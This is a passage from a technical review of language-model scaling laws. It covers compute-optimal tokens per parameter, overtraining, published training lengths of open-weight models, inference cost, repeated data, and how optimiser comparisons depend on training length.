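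Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the possible causes with over 900 training runs, using two datasets and 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result, before any correction for batch size, and then changed the set-up piece by piece. The results for the RefinedWeb dataset are below, and the exponents for the other dataset were within 0.03 of these.

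| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| No decay, but batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned for each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

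The last-layer correction adds the compute used by the layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out this compute understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend across sizes.

In the older set-up, the warmup, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model on a small budget, the best run would have ended before then. Such a model had to train for longer than was otherwise worthwhile to get past the warmup. This inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

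Batch size caused a similar problem. With the older study's batches of 524,000 tokens, a 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets only about 190 steps. Smaller batches allow more steps but make the squared gradients noisier, so AdamW has to average them over more steps. Porian and colleagues got poor results from small batches with β₂ at 0.95, which averages over about 20 steps, and better results at 0.99 or 0.999, which average over about 100 and 1,000.

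With these settings tuned and the learning rate constant after warmup, the exponent was 0.50, and the predicted best model size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets, but it had moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, so it was not the main cause of the disagreement.

The warmup and the tuning account for about three-fifths of the fall in the exponent from 0.84 to 0.50, and neither changes the model or the data. An experimenter with a badly set optimiser can therefore measure the wrong stopping point and, by extrapolating from it, recommend a model several times too large.

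The explanation has some limits. Porian and colleagues used about as much compute as the older study, far less than Hoffmann and colleagues, and all three flaws should fade as models grow. They also tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured a result near 20, though their analysis of the tuning runs suggests that this effect was small. Pearce and Song also independently identified the last layer and the tuning of the learning rate as causes, using models of up to 5 million parameters.

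### Runs beyond the compute-optimal length

A developer who wants a small, cheap model may train it for much longer than is compute-optimal. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) examined whether the loss remains predictable in such runs. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

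If the size and data exponents are equal, the familiar formula for the loss becomes

L = E + (a M^η + b M^−η) × C^−η

where M is the number of tokens per parameter, C is the compute and η is half the shared exponent. Changing M changes the factor in brackets but not the rate at which the loss improves with compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss for each value of M should therefore fall along its own straight line, parallel to the others. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern on all three datasets. From five runs with at most 411 million parameters, they accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute as the five together.

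The formula also gives the effect of overtraining on loss. A run with k times the best number of tokens per parameter, and the same compute, has a reducible loss of (k^η + k^−η) / 2 times the minimum. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, η is about 0.18. At k = 32, as in the run of 900 billion tokens, the reducible loss is about 20% above the minimum, and matching the loss of a compute-optimal run takes about 2.7 times the compute. Both figures are the same for a run with 1/32 of the best number of tokens per parameter.

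Gadre and colleagues tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter and did not retune them for longer runs. Their results show that loss is predictable when the settings are fixed, but settings tuned for 640 tokens per parameter might have reached a lower loss at that length.

### Recent estimates

All these studies find that it is best to stop training before convergence. The fixed-budget experiments support this without any fitted formula, since the model with the lowest loss at a given budget would still improve with more tokens. How long before convergence to stop is still disputed.

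Some of the dispute comes from how the data are analysed. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the data from the fixed-budget experiments, so other researchers rely on the reconstruction by Besiroglu and colleagues. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a formula with preset exponents to 235 of the reconstructed points. The resulting growth rates, 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for tokens, agree with the original ones, but the best ratio is about 36 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

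*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a lower ratio from new training runs, 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two modern web datasets. The ratio did not change noticeably with compute or the text selection method.

Videau and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best ratio falls as compute grows. They estimated it directly from a large public set of runs, by finding where a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the range of the data, their estimates fall to between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. The formula with separate size and data terms, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380. The two approaches agree much better within the range of the data, so the choice between them matters most for the largest models, where experiments require the most compute.

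The best number of training tokens per parameter also depends on the model's design. The figure of 20 came from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, called the active parameters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) cites scaling studies in which adding experts raised the best number of tokens per active parameter.

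### A larger best model with Muon

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, measured how much larger the best model is with Muon than with Adam. They set three compute budgets, enough to train models of 190, 380 and 640 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and varied the model's width at each budget to find the lowest loss. The last column is calculated from the ratios, since at fixed compute the model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the tokens per parameter.

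| Budget, as the size of a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter | Best tokens per parameter, Adam | Best tokens per parameter, Muon | Size of best Muon model relative to best Adam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 13.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 380 million | 11.5 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 640 million | 8.8 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Qiu and colleagues summarise these results as 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, a ratio of 1.3. This ratio is close to Muon's compute saving in their main experiments, as expected if Muon makes each token more useful but leaves the converged loss unchanged. But the gap between the optimisers narrows at each larger budget, and three budgets are too few to tell whether it would level off or disappear.

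Both figures are well below 20, and Qiu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Their text may contain more information per token than older datasets, and their careful tuning may let a model of a given size learn from fewer tokens. They point out that in the extreme case of a very small learning rate, the best number of tokens per parameter would grow in proportion to 1/η, where η is now the learning rate. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the ratio was stable across selection methods, which is some evidence against the first explanation. The second fits Porian and colleagues' finding that tuning changes the measured optimum.

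Qiu and colleagues expect other matrix-preconditioned optimisers to favour larger models too, but they did not measure the best ratio for SOAP or Shampoo. The data factors that Volkova and colleagues estimated for SOAP also suggest that it favours larger models, although all their runs used more tokens per parameter than the best values in the table.

A comparison at 20 tokens per parameter therefore suits neither optimiser. According to the summary figures, this ratio is about twice the best one for Adam and about 2.7 times the best one for Muon. When Qiu and colleagues used the best model size for each optimiser, both improved on the Adam baseline at 20 tokens per parameter.

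## How long developers train large models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish how many tokens they trained on. Most now use far more than the 7 to 40 tokens per parameter suggested by recent scaling experiments. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian technology company Yandex trained a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token on 17.5 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 tokens for each of those parameters. The ratios from the scaling experiments are meant to minimise loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also have to pay to run the finished model.

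### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. The experts are small networks within a layer, and a component called the router selects which of them process each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 384 experts in each layer, of which the router selects six per token, and one additional expert that processes every token. Only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token.

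In a mixture of experts, an expert does no calculation for a token it does not receive, so the N in C ≈ 6 × N × D counts only the active parameters. The inactive experts still help the model, since they hold what it has learned from other tokens. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel trained a dense model and a mixture of experts, each with 1.3 billion active parameters, on the same 4 trillion tokens (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, 2026). The mixture, which had 6.9 billion parameters in total, matched the dense model's final average benchmark score after about 500 billion tokens.

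*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, compares two models of similar total size. A dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which 4.7 billion were active, trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. The mixture's loss stayed close behind the dense model's throughout. The dense model had 680 tokens per parameter, while the mixture had 4,700 per active parameter and about 610 per total parameter. The mixture also had a new attention design, which may have helped it.

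The number of tokens per active parameter therefore exaggerates how overtrained a mixture of experts is by the standards of a dense model. The table below gives both ratios but no Chinchilla ratio, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is for dense models.

### Published training lengths

The figures for the older models come from the GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), Hoffmann and colleagues, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The newer reports include *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the start-up Arcee AI.

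| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Optimiser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175, dense | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Adam | Brown and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70, dense | 1.4 | 20 | 20 | AdamW | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 8, dense | 15 | 1,900 | 1,900 | AdamW | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
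| Llama 3 405B | 405, dense | 15.6 | 39 | 39 | AdamW | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 22 | AdamW | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 / 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 16 | MuonClip | *Kimi K2* |
| Trinity Large | 400 / 13 | 17 | 1,300 | 43 | Muon | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | 744 / 40 | 28.5 | 710 | 38 | Muon | *GLM-5* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 / 12 | 25 | 2,100 | 210 | AdamW | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
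| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 / 55 | 20 | 360 | 36 | AdamW | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 32 | 2,500 | 110 | Muon | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 670 | 21 | Muon | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 / 3 | 17.5 | 5,800 | 220 | Muon | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8, dense | 21.9 | 5,800 | 5,800 | AdamW | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 376 / 24 | 15.1 | 640 | 40 | AdamW | *K2-Horizon* |

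MuonClip is Muon with an added safeguard against instability in the attention layers. The K2-Horizon parameter counts leave out the input and output embeddings.

The small dense models are overtrained by any estimate, but this is less clear for the largest models. Meta's scaling law predicted that the best model for Llama 3 405B's compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what Meta trained. The largest mixtures of experts were trained on hundreds of tokens per active parameter but only 16 to 43 per total parameter, and nobody has established the compute-optimal training length for models of that design and size.

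Developers also tend to use about the same number of tokens for every model in a family. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, trained on 21.9 trillion tokens each, and the token counts of the two DeepSeek-V4 models differ by only a trillion. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore largely results from the model's size and the amount of text the developer had prepared.

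Developers trained all the models in the table up to DeepSeek-V3 with Adam or AdamW, but they now train many of the newer ones with Muon. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, found that most of the leading open mixtures of experts use Muon for their weight matrices. One is Moonshot's latest model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. Another is MiMo-V2.6, whose developer switched most of the weight matrices from AdamW to Muown partway through training. Many of these runs are far longer than those used to compare optimisers. Yandex trained on about 290 times as many tokens as the dense-model rule of 20 per active parameter, whereas the runs behind Wen and colleagues' fits stopped at eight times the rule.

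### Loss at the end of training

Even very long runs end before the model stops improving. When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it put the compute-optimal training length for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens. It reported that both this model and the 70-billion-parameter one kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the training text brought a roughly equal gain. Meta was describing performance in general, not loss specifically.

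*K2-Horizon* reports that, in the second of two pretraining phases, its largest model's loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and ended at 0.98 after 240,000 steps. The last 0.03 of that drop took about 6.4 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed at its peak until the end, so a falling learning rate cannot have caused the slowdown. The developers changed the data and reset the optimiser's running averages at the start of the phase, and part of the early drop was probably recovery from these changes.

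Such a run usually ends when its compute budget runs out. The Korean model A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, had a "strict training timeline" of about 75 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H200 processors, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Its successor, A.X K2, had about 70 days on 512 of the newer B200 processors. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers estimated the compute available in that time, treated it as fixed, and designed the model to fit.

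Developers also aim for more than a lower loss. Yandex found that loss on held-out text from the training distribution poorly predicted how models would rank on benchmarks. NVIDIA merged checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra in many ways and chose a merge that balanced knowledge, mathematics and programming. A developer who judges a model by its benchmark scores may prefer a different training length from one who looks only at loss, though neither example contradicts the argument for stopping early.

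### The cost of using the model

The main economic reason for overtraining is that a smaller model is cheaper each time someone uses it. For widely used models, Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, note, the recurring cost of use far exceeds the one-time cost of pretraining. Sardana, Portes and colleagues built this cost into the scaling laws in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). At about two operations per parameter per token, a model that processes I tokens over its lifetime needs

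total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × I

Take the earlier pair of models with equal predicted loss, one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens and one with 34 billion trained on 640 billion. Their costs in operations are:

| | 8 billion parameters | 34 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Each token in use | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total after 1 trillion tokens in use | 7.4 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
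| Total after 100 trillion tokens in use | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model costs 5.9 × 10²³ more operations to train and saves 5.2 × 10¹⁰ on every token in use. It breaks even after

5.9 × 10²³ / 5.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 11 trillion tokens

A service that processed 100 billion tokens a day would get there in under four months.

The same balancing argument that gave the compute-optimal length also gives the best length for a known amount of use. A larger model adds to the cost of both training and use, while a longer run adds only to the cost of training. At the lowest total cost for a given loss,

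data term / size term = (α / β) × (training compute / total compute)

If the developer expects half of the total compute to go to using the model, the ratio of the data term to the size term should be half that of a compute-optimal run. For the 8-billion-parameter model the ratio is 0.18, which would be optimal if the model processed about 190 trillion tokens in use. Its training would still stop short of convergence, because the data term approaches zero only as training's share of the total compute approaches zero.

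These figures have the same weaknesses as the fitted formula. They are also calculated as if every operation cost the same. A model that writes text one token at a time often leaves part of its processor idle, so each operation costs more in use than in training. This strengthens the case for a small model. Sardana and colleagues tested the other assumption, that small models keep learning, by training 47 models for up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality was still improving at the longest lengths.

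Demand for models that are cheap to run has grown with reasoning models, which can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens before they answer, as Sirovatka and colleagues point out. Developers meet this demand by combining longer training with a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on more than twice as many tokens. By the active-parameter formula, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. It nevertheless scored higher on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks than DeepSeek-V3.2, a descendant of V3 with the same number of parameters. DeepSeek had also changed the architecture, the data and the optimiser, so longer training explains only part of the improvement.

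### When text runs short

The strongest objection to treating early stopping as normal is that developers may run out of text before compute. If model size and training tokens grow in proportion, using a hundred times as much compute requires ten times as much text. Scaling up DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way would take 330 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

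A developer with spare compute and no new text has to train on the old text again. With enough repetition, early stopping once more serves to prevent overfitting, and the optimiser that lowers the training loss fastest may no longer produce the best model.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured the value of repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as U tokens repeated R times after the first pass:

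D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15.4

Four passes over the same text help about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, so almost nothing is lost by repeating it. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much fresh text and forty to 15.2 times, and no number of passes exceeds 16.4 times. The formula does not describe overfitting, because in it extra repetition never does harm, even once it has stopped helping.

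In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. With standard settings, adding passes and parameters eventually made the models overfit. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They predicted that their best combination of these methods would match the baseline with 5.17 times less text. They then trained a single model, eight times smaller than the averaged models together, to imitate them, and it kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

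These experiments were small, but they show that scarce text changes the best hyperparameters as well as the best stopping point. The problem may be worse for mixtures of experts, which are now in use. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, based on models with about 80 million to 1 billion active parameters.

The large models in the table do not yet seem to be in this position. DeepSeek's runs used 32 and 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion. Four of the K2-Horizon models made about one pass through a corpus of 22 trillion, and Arcee sampled 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. These runs all made far fewer than four passes, although some valuable sources may appear more often than the rest.

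Part of the reason is that developers now generate training text. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic. For the Trinity models, the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion, mostly by having language models rephrase good web pages, for instance as questions and answers. A rephrased page repeats much of its source's content, so a model may see the same facts several times in one pass through the data. It is unclear how far rephrasing can replace new text.

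The objection already applies where relevant text is scarce, as it is for many smaller languages and specialised subjects. It can also apply to a late stage of training on a small, carefully chosen collection. When Kim and colleagues used their methods to continue training a model on mathematical text, they got the same result with 17.5 times less text.

### Gaps in the published record

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish neither the token counts nor the optimisers of their leading models, so the table covers only developers who are open about their training. Those developers may differ from the closed laboratories in budget, access to text and how much they expect their models to be used.

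The counts are not strictly comparable either. The figure for GLM-5 includes mid-training, a later stage on selected text and longer documents, while the figure for the largest K2-Horizon model excludes 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training. Tokenisers also divide text differently. On one Chinese sample, Sirovatka and colleagues measured 1.38 characters per token for Trinity and 1.54 for DeepSeek R1, so the same text would count as about 12% more tokens for Trinity. These differences are small compared with the range in the table, but large enough to matter when comparing models with similar ratios.

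Some published models were not meant to be as good as possible. Vooturi and colleagues stopped training a model with 220 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens, or 10 per active parameter, because they only wanted to show that their system could train it.

A developer's choice of optimiser is also weak evidence that the optimiser was the best available. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW, although *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP did better in the company's own experiments. Repeating a run of 20 trillion tokens with a second optimiser would double the compute required, so developers rely on shorter tests. Yandex compared its candidate designs and hyperparameters on 2 trillion tokens each, about a ninth of the final pretraining length. It also found that data augmentation methods that had worked in short runs needed substantial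 revision before they helped in the full run.

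## Why the best optimiser depends on when training stops

A short test run is a reliable guide to a long one only if the same optimiser leads at the end of both. A model with two parameters is enough to show how the lead can change.

### Steep and shallow directions

Zhang and colleagues studied training with a simplified problem, the noisy quadratic model, in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019). The loss is a bowl:

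loss = ½ (h₁w₁² + h₂w₂² + …)

Each w is the distance from the minimum along one direction, and each h is the curvature in that direction. The bowl is steep where h is large and shallow where h is small. At every step the optimiser receives the true gradient plus random noise, because a batch is only a sample of the data. If the noise has variance c, SGD with a constant learning rate η and a batch of one example has this expected loss in each direction after t steps:

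(1 − ηh)^(2t) × starting loss + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] × ηc / (2(2 − ηh))

The first part of the loss is what remains of the starting loss. It vanishes within a few steps in steep directions but slowly in shallow ones. The second part comes from the noise and rises to a floor, where each step adds as much error as it removes. A higher learning rate removes the starting loss faster but raises the floor. Doubling the batch size halves the floor.

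Take two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, a starting loss of 0.5 in each, and a noise variance of 0.1 times the curvature. The formula gives these losses for two learning rates:

| Steps | η = 0.5: steep | η = 0.5: shallow | η = 0.5: total | η = 0.05: steep | η = 0.05: shallow | η = 0.05: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.1836 | 0.20 | 0.0013 | 0.4524 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.0167 | 0.0001 | 0.017 | 0.0013 | 0.1839 | 0.19 |
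| 10,000 | 0.0167 | 0.0001 | 0.017 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 | 0.0013 |

After 1,000 steps, the loss with the higher learning rate is eleven times lower than with the lower rate. But it has already levelled off, and the loss with the lower rate falls below it at about 3,500 steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss with the lower rate is thirteen times lower.

The same can happen between two optimisers. Zhang and colleagues model methods such as Adam as preconditioning, which divides each direction's gradient by a power of its curvature. Dividing by the full curvature makes both directions converge at the same rate, but amplifies the noise in the shallow one. With η = 0.05, the preconditioned method reaches a loss of 0.0026 within 100 steps, far below SGD's loss at either learning rate. Its loss then stops falling, and by step 10,000 SGD with η = 0.05 has a lower loss.

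This second reversal depends on keeping the same settings for the longer run. Lowering the preconditioned method's learning rate to 0.005 reduces its loss after 10,000 steps to about 0.0003, well below SGD's 0.0013. Retuning each optimiser for every training length can therefore produce a different ranking from keeping the settings fixed.

The model assumes a bowl-shaped loss with constant curvature, which real networks do not have, and noise that lines up with the directions of curvature. Zhang and colleagues chose curvatures of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/10,000, which resembled those they estimated for an image-recognition network. They set the noise variance equal to the curvature, a relation that held closely for that kind of network and moderately well for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They tested the model's predictions about batch size on several image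 networks and a two-layer transformer. As predicted, momentum did not help with small batches, and preconditioned methods kept benefiting from larger batches after SGD no longer did. These experiments support the model in general, but they did not test whether optimiser rankings reverse with training length.

### Settings chosen for quick gains

Tuning on short runs favours settings that neglect the shallow directions. Wu and colleagues named this effect short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018). They used a noisy quadratic problem with 1,000 directions and compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum of SGD over 250 steps:

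| How the settings were chosen | Loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|
| At each step, to minimise the loss after the next step | 63.86 |
| One fixed pair, tuned for the whole run | 42.19 |
| A full schedule, tuned for the loss at step 250 | 4.25 |

Choosing the learning rate at each step to give the lowest loss after that step produced the worst result. If the rate is lowered immediately, the fluctuations in the steep directions are damped and the loss drops a lot, but the rate is then too low for much progress in the shallow directions. The schedule tuned for step 250 kept the rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and the loss in the steep directions hardly fell during those steps.

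The two-direction example shows the same benefit from waiting to lower the learning rate. If SGD runs at η = 0.5 for 1,000 steps and then at η = 0.05 for another 100, its loss drops from 0.017 to 0.0014. That is almost as low as the loss after 10,000 steps at the lower rate.

The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues showed that the step-by-step choice is optimal when there is no noise. It is also optimal for SGD without momentum if the curvature and the noise are equal in every direction. Language-model training has noisy gradients and very uneven curvature. Large batches and good preconditioners should weaken the bias, though Wu and colleagues left open whether existing optimisers could remove it.

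They also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They searched for the starting learning rate and decay exponent, which sets how quickly the rate falls, that gave the lowest training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best decay exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best one for 20,000. When they used the 100-step schedule for 20,000 steps, the final training loss was over a thousand times higher than with the schedule chosen for 20,000. The training loss on such a small task can fall almost to zero, so ratios this large are unlikely in language models.

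A short run is a better guide to a longer one if it ends with its own learning-rate decay. On the quadratic problem, Wu and colleagues measured the loss after a number of steps at a fixed learning rate, and again after 50 more steps in which the rate decayed rapidly. The second measurement favoured higher learning rates, because the decay removed most of the noise and revealed the progress in the shallow directions.

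Learning-rate decay can also shrink the differences between optimisers. With small batches, Zhang and colleagues found that an optimised schedule brought plain SGD close to the lowest loss that any method could reach from the same number of examples. With large batches, where noise matters less, schedules gave no improvement over a fixed learning rate, and the optimiser itself had to handle the uneven curvature.

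### Three forms of advantage

Even with every setting tuned for every length, one optimiser can be better than another in different ways. Suppose that a model of fixed size, trained with a baseline optimiser on D tokens, has the loss

L = L∞ + b / D^β

where L∞ is the converged loss. A better optimiser could change any of the three constants:

| Advantage | Loss with the better optimiser | Token multiplier |
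|---|---|---|
| Constant token multiplier | L∞ + b / (mD)^β | m at every length |
| Faster rate of improvement | L∞ + b′ / D^β′, with β′ > β | grows as D^(β′/β − 1) |
| Lower final loss | L∞ − δ + b / D^β | (1 − δD^β / b)^(−1/β), which becomes infinite |

The multiplier becomes infinite in the last case because the better optimiser eventually reaches a loss that the baseline could not reach however long it trained. Everett and Qiu say that an optimiser "outscales" another when its token multiplier grows with training length, whether because of a faster rate, a lower final loss or both.

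Short runs may not distinguish these cases. The table compares three hypothetical optimisers on a model with 1 billion parameters, using the refitted loss law of Besiroglu and colleagues for the baseline. Each optimiser has a multiplier of 1.4 at 20 billion tokens, and for the one with the faster rate, the multiplier grows as D^0.15. Each cell gives the multiplier and, in brackets, the reduction in loss in nats.

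| Advantage | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant token multiplier | 1.4 (0.041) | 1.4 (0.018) | 1.4 (0.008) |
| Faster rate of improvement | 1.4 (0.041) | 2.0 (0.034) | 2.8 (0.021) |
| Lower final loss | 1.4 (0.041) | 2.4 (0.041) | 15 (0.041) |

At 20 billion tokens, the three optimisers have the same loss. At 200 billion, the one with the faster rate and the one with the lower final loss still differ by only 0.007 nats. By about 7 trillion, the baseline can no longer match the optimiser with the lower final loss at all.

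If the multiplier is constant, one careful comparison at any length predicts the ranking at every other length.

Showing that an optimiser has a faster rate requires comparisons at several training lengths, since a single comparison cannot show whether the multiplier is growing. The optimiser that is better in the long run may start behind. If its multiplier is 0.6 in a short run and grows as D^0.15, it needs about 30 times as many tokens to catch up. Choosing on the basis of the short run would then give the worse optimiser for any run beyond the catch-up point.

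We can predict a lower final loss from a short run only if nothing else differs, because the loss is then lower by the same number of nats at every run length. In practice, a lower final loss may come with slower progress. In the two-direction example, the lower learning rate has the lower floor, but this advantage appears only after thousands of steps.

### What a loss gap is worth in tokens

A small reduction in loss can be worth a large number of tokens when a model is already close to its converged loss. The conversion follows from the same formula. If an optimiser's loss is lower than the baseline's by some gap after the same number of tokens, the baseline has to reduce its data term, b / D^β, by that gap to catch up. Therefore

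token multiplier = (1 − gap / data term)^(−1/β)

With the refitted law, β is 0.3658. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.0316, so a gap of 0.01 nats gives

(1 − 0.01 / 0.0316)^(−2.73) = 0.684^(−2.73) ≈ 2.8

The baseline would need about 42 trillion tokens to make up the difference. The same gap is worth much less in shorter runs:

| Parameters | Tokens | Data term | Multiplier for a gap of 0.01 nats |
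|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.356 | 1.08 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0752 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.0316 | 2.8 |

These multipliers depend heavily on the fitted constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original values, the multipliers for the two large models would be 1.3 and 1.7.

The conversion also magnifies mistakes. If an experimenter tunes the baseline slightly badly and its loss is 0.01 nats higher as a result, the other optimiser would appear to save 8% of tokens in the 1-billion-parameter run and almost two-thirds in the long 8-billion-parameter run. Comparisons close to convergence therefore need more precise tuning, at the run lengths where tuning takes the most compute.

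Qiu and colleagues use a related conversion for experiments in which model size grows along with compute. If the loss falls with compute C as C^(−a), a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/a times as large. Estimates of a for language models are as low as 0.05, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute. This difference is as large as the advantage over AdamW that they measured for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. A 2% error in loss from poor settings could therefore hide the whole advantage or create a false one.

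### The dispute over exponents

Researchers disagree about whether optimisers differ only by a constant factor or also in the exponents of the loss law. Volkova and colleagues fitted losses with shared exponents and a separate data factor for each optimiser, which assumes a constant token multiplier when the size factor is 1. Their fits predicted the losses of larger models well, but the reported errors on the runs used for fitting were at least three times those of separate fits, so the shared exponents do not fully describe those runs.

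Their data are also consistent with a modest difference in exponents. At each model size, the longest run was less than seven times as long as the shortest. Over that range, a multiplier that grew as D^0.15 would rise by only a third.

The theory of Volkova and colleagues does not settle the matter either. To turn the different exponents in their quadratic problem into a constant factor, they assume that the measured loss is a power of the theoretical loss, and they choose a different power for each optimiser. If they used the same power for every optimiser, the exponents would still differ.

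The exponents in Ramani and Jain's random-feature regression describe how the loss falls with model size, not with training length. On data meant to resemble language, the exponents for their stand-ins for Muon and AdamW differed by more than the uncertainties could explain. The exponents were closer, at 0.35 and 0.30, on data with a flatter spectrum, in which the directions vary by more similar amounts. They therefore predict that flattening the spectrum of a language model's training data would reduce Muon's advantage, but they have not tested this on a language model.

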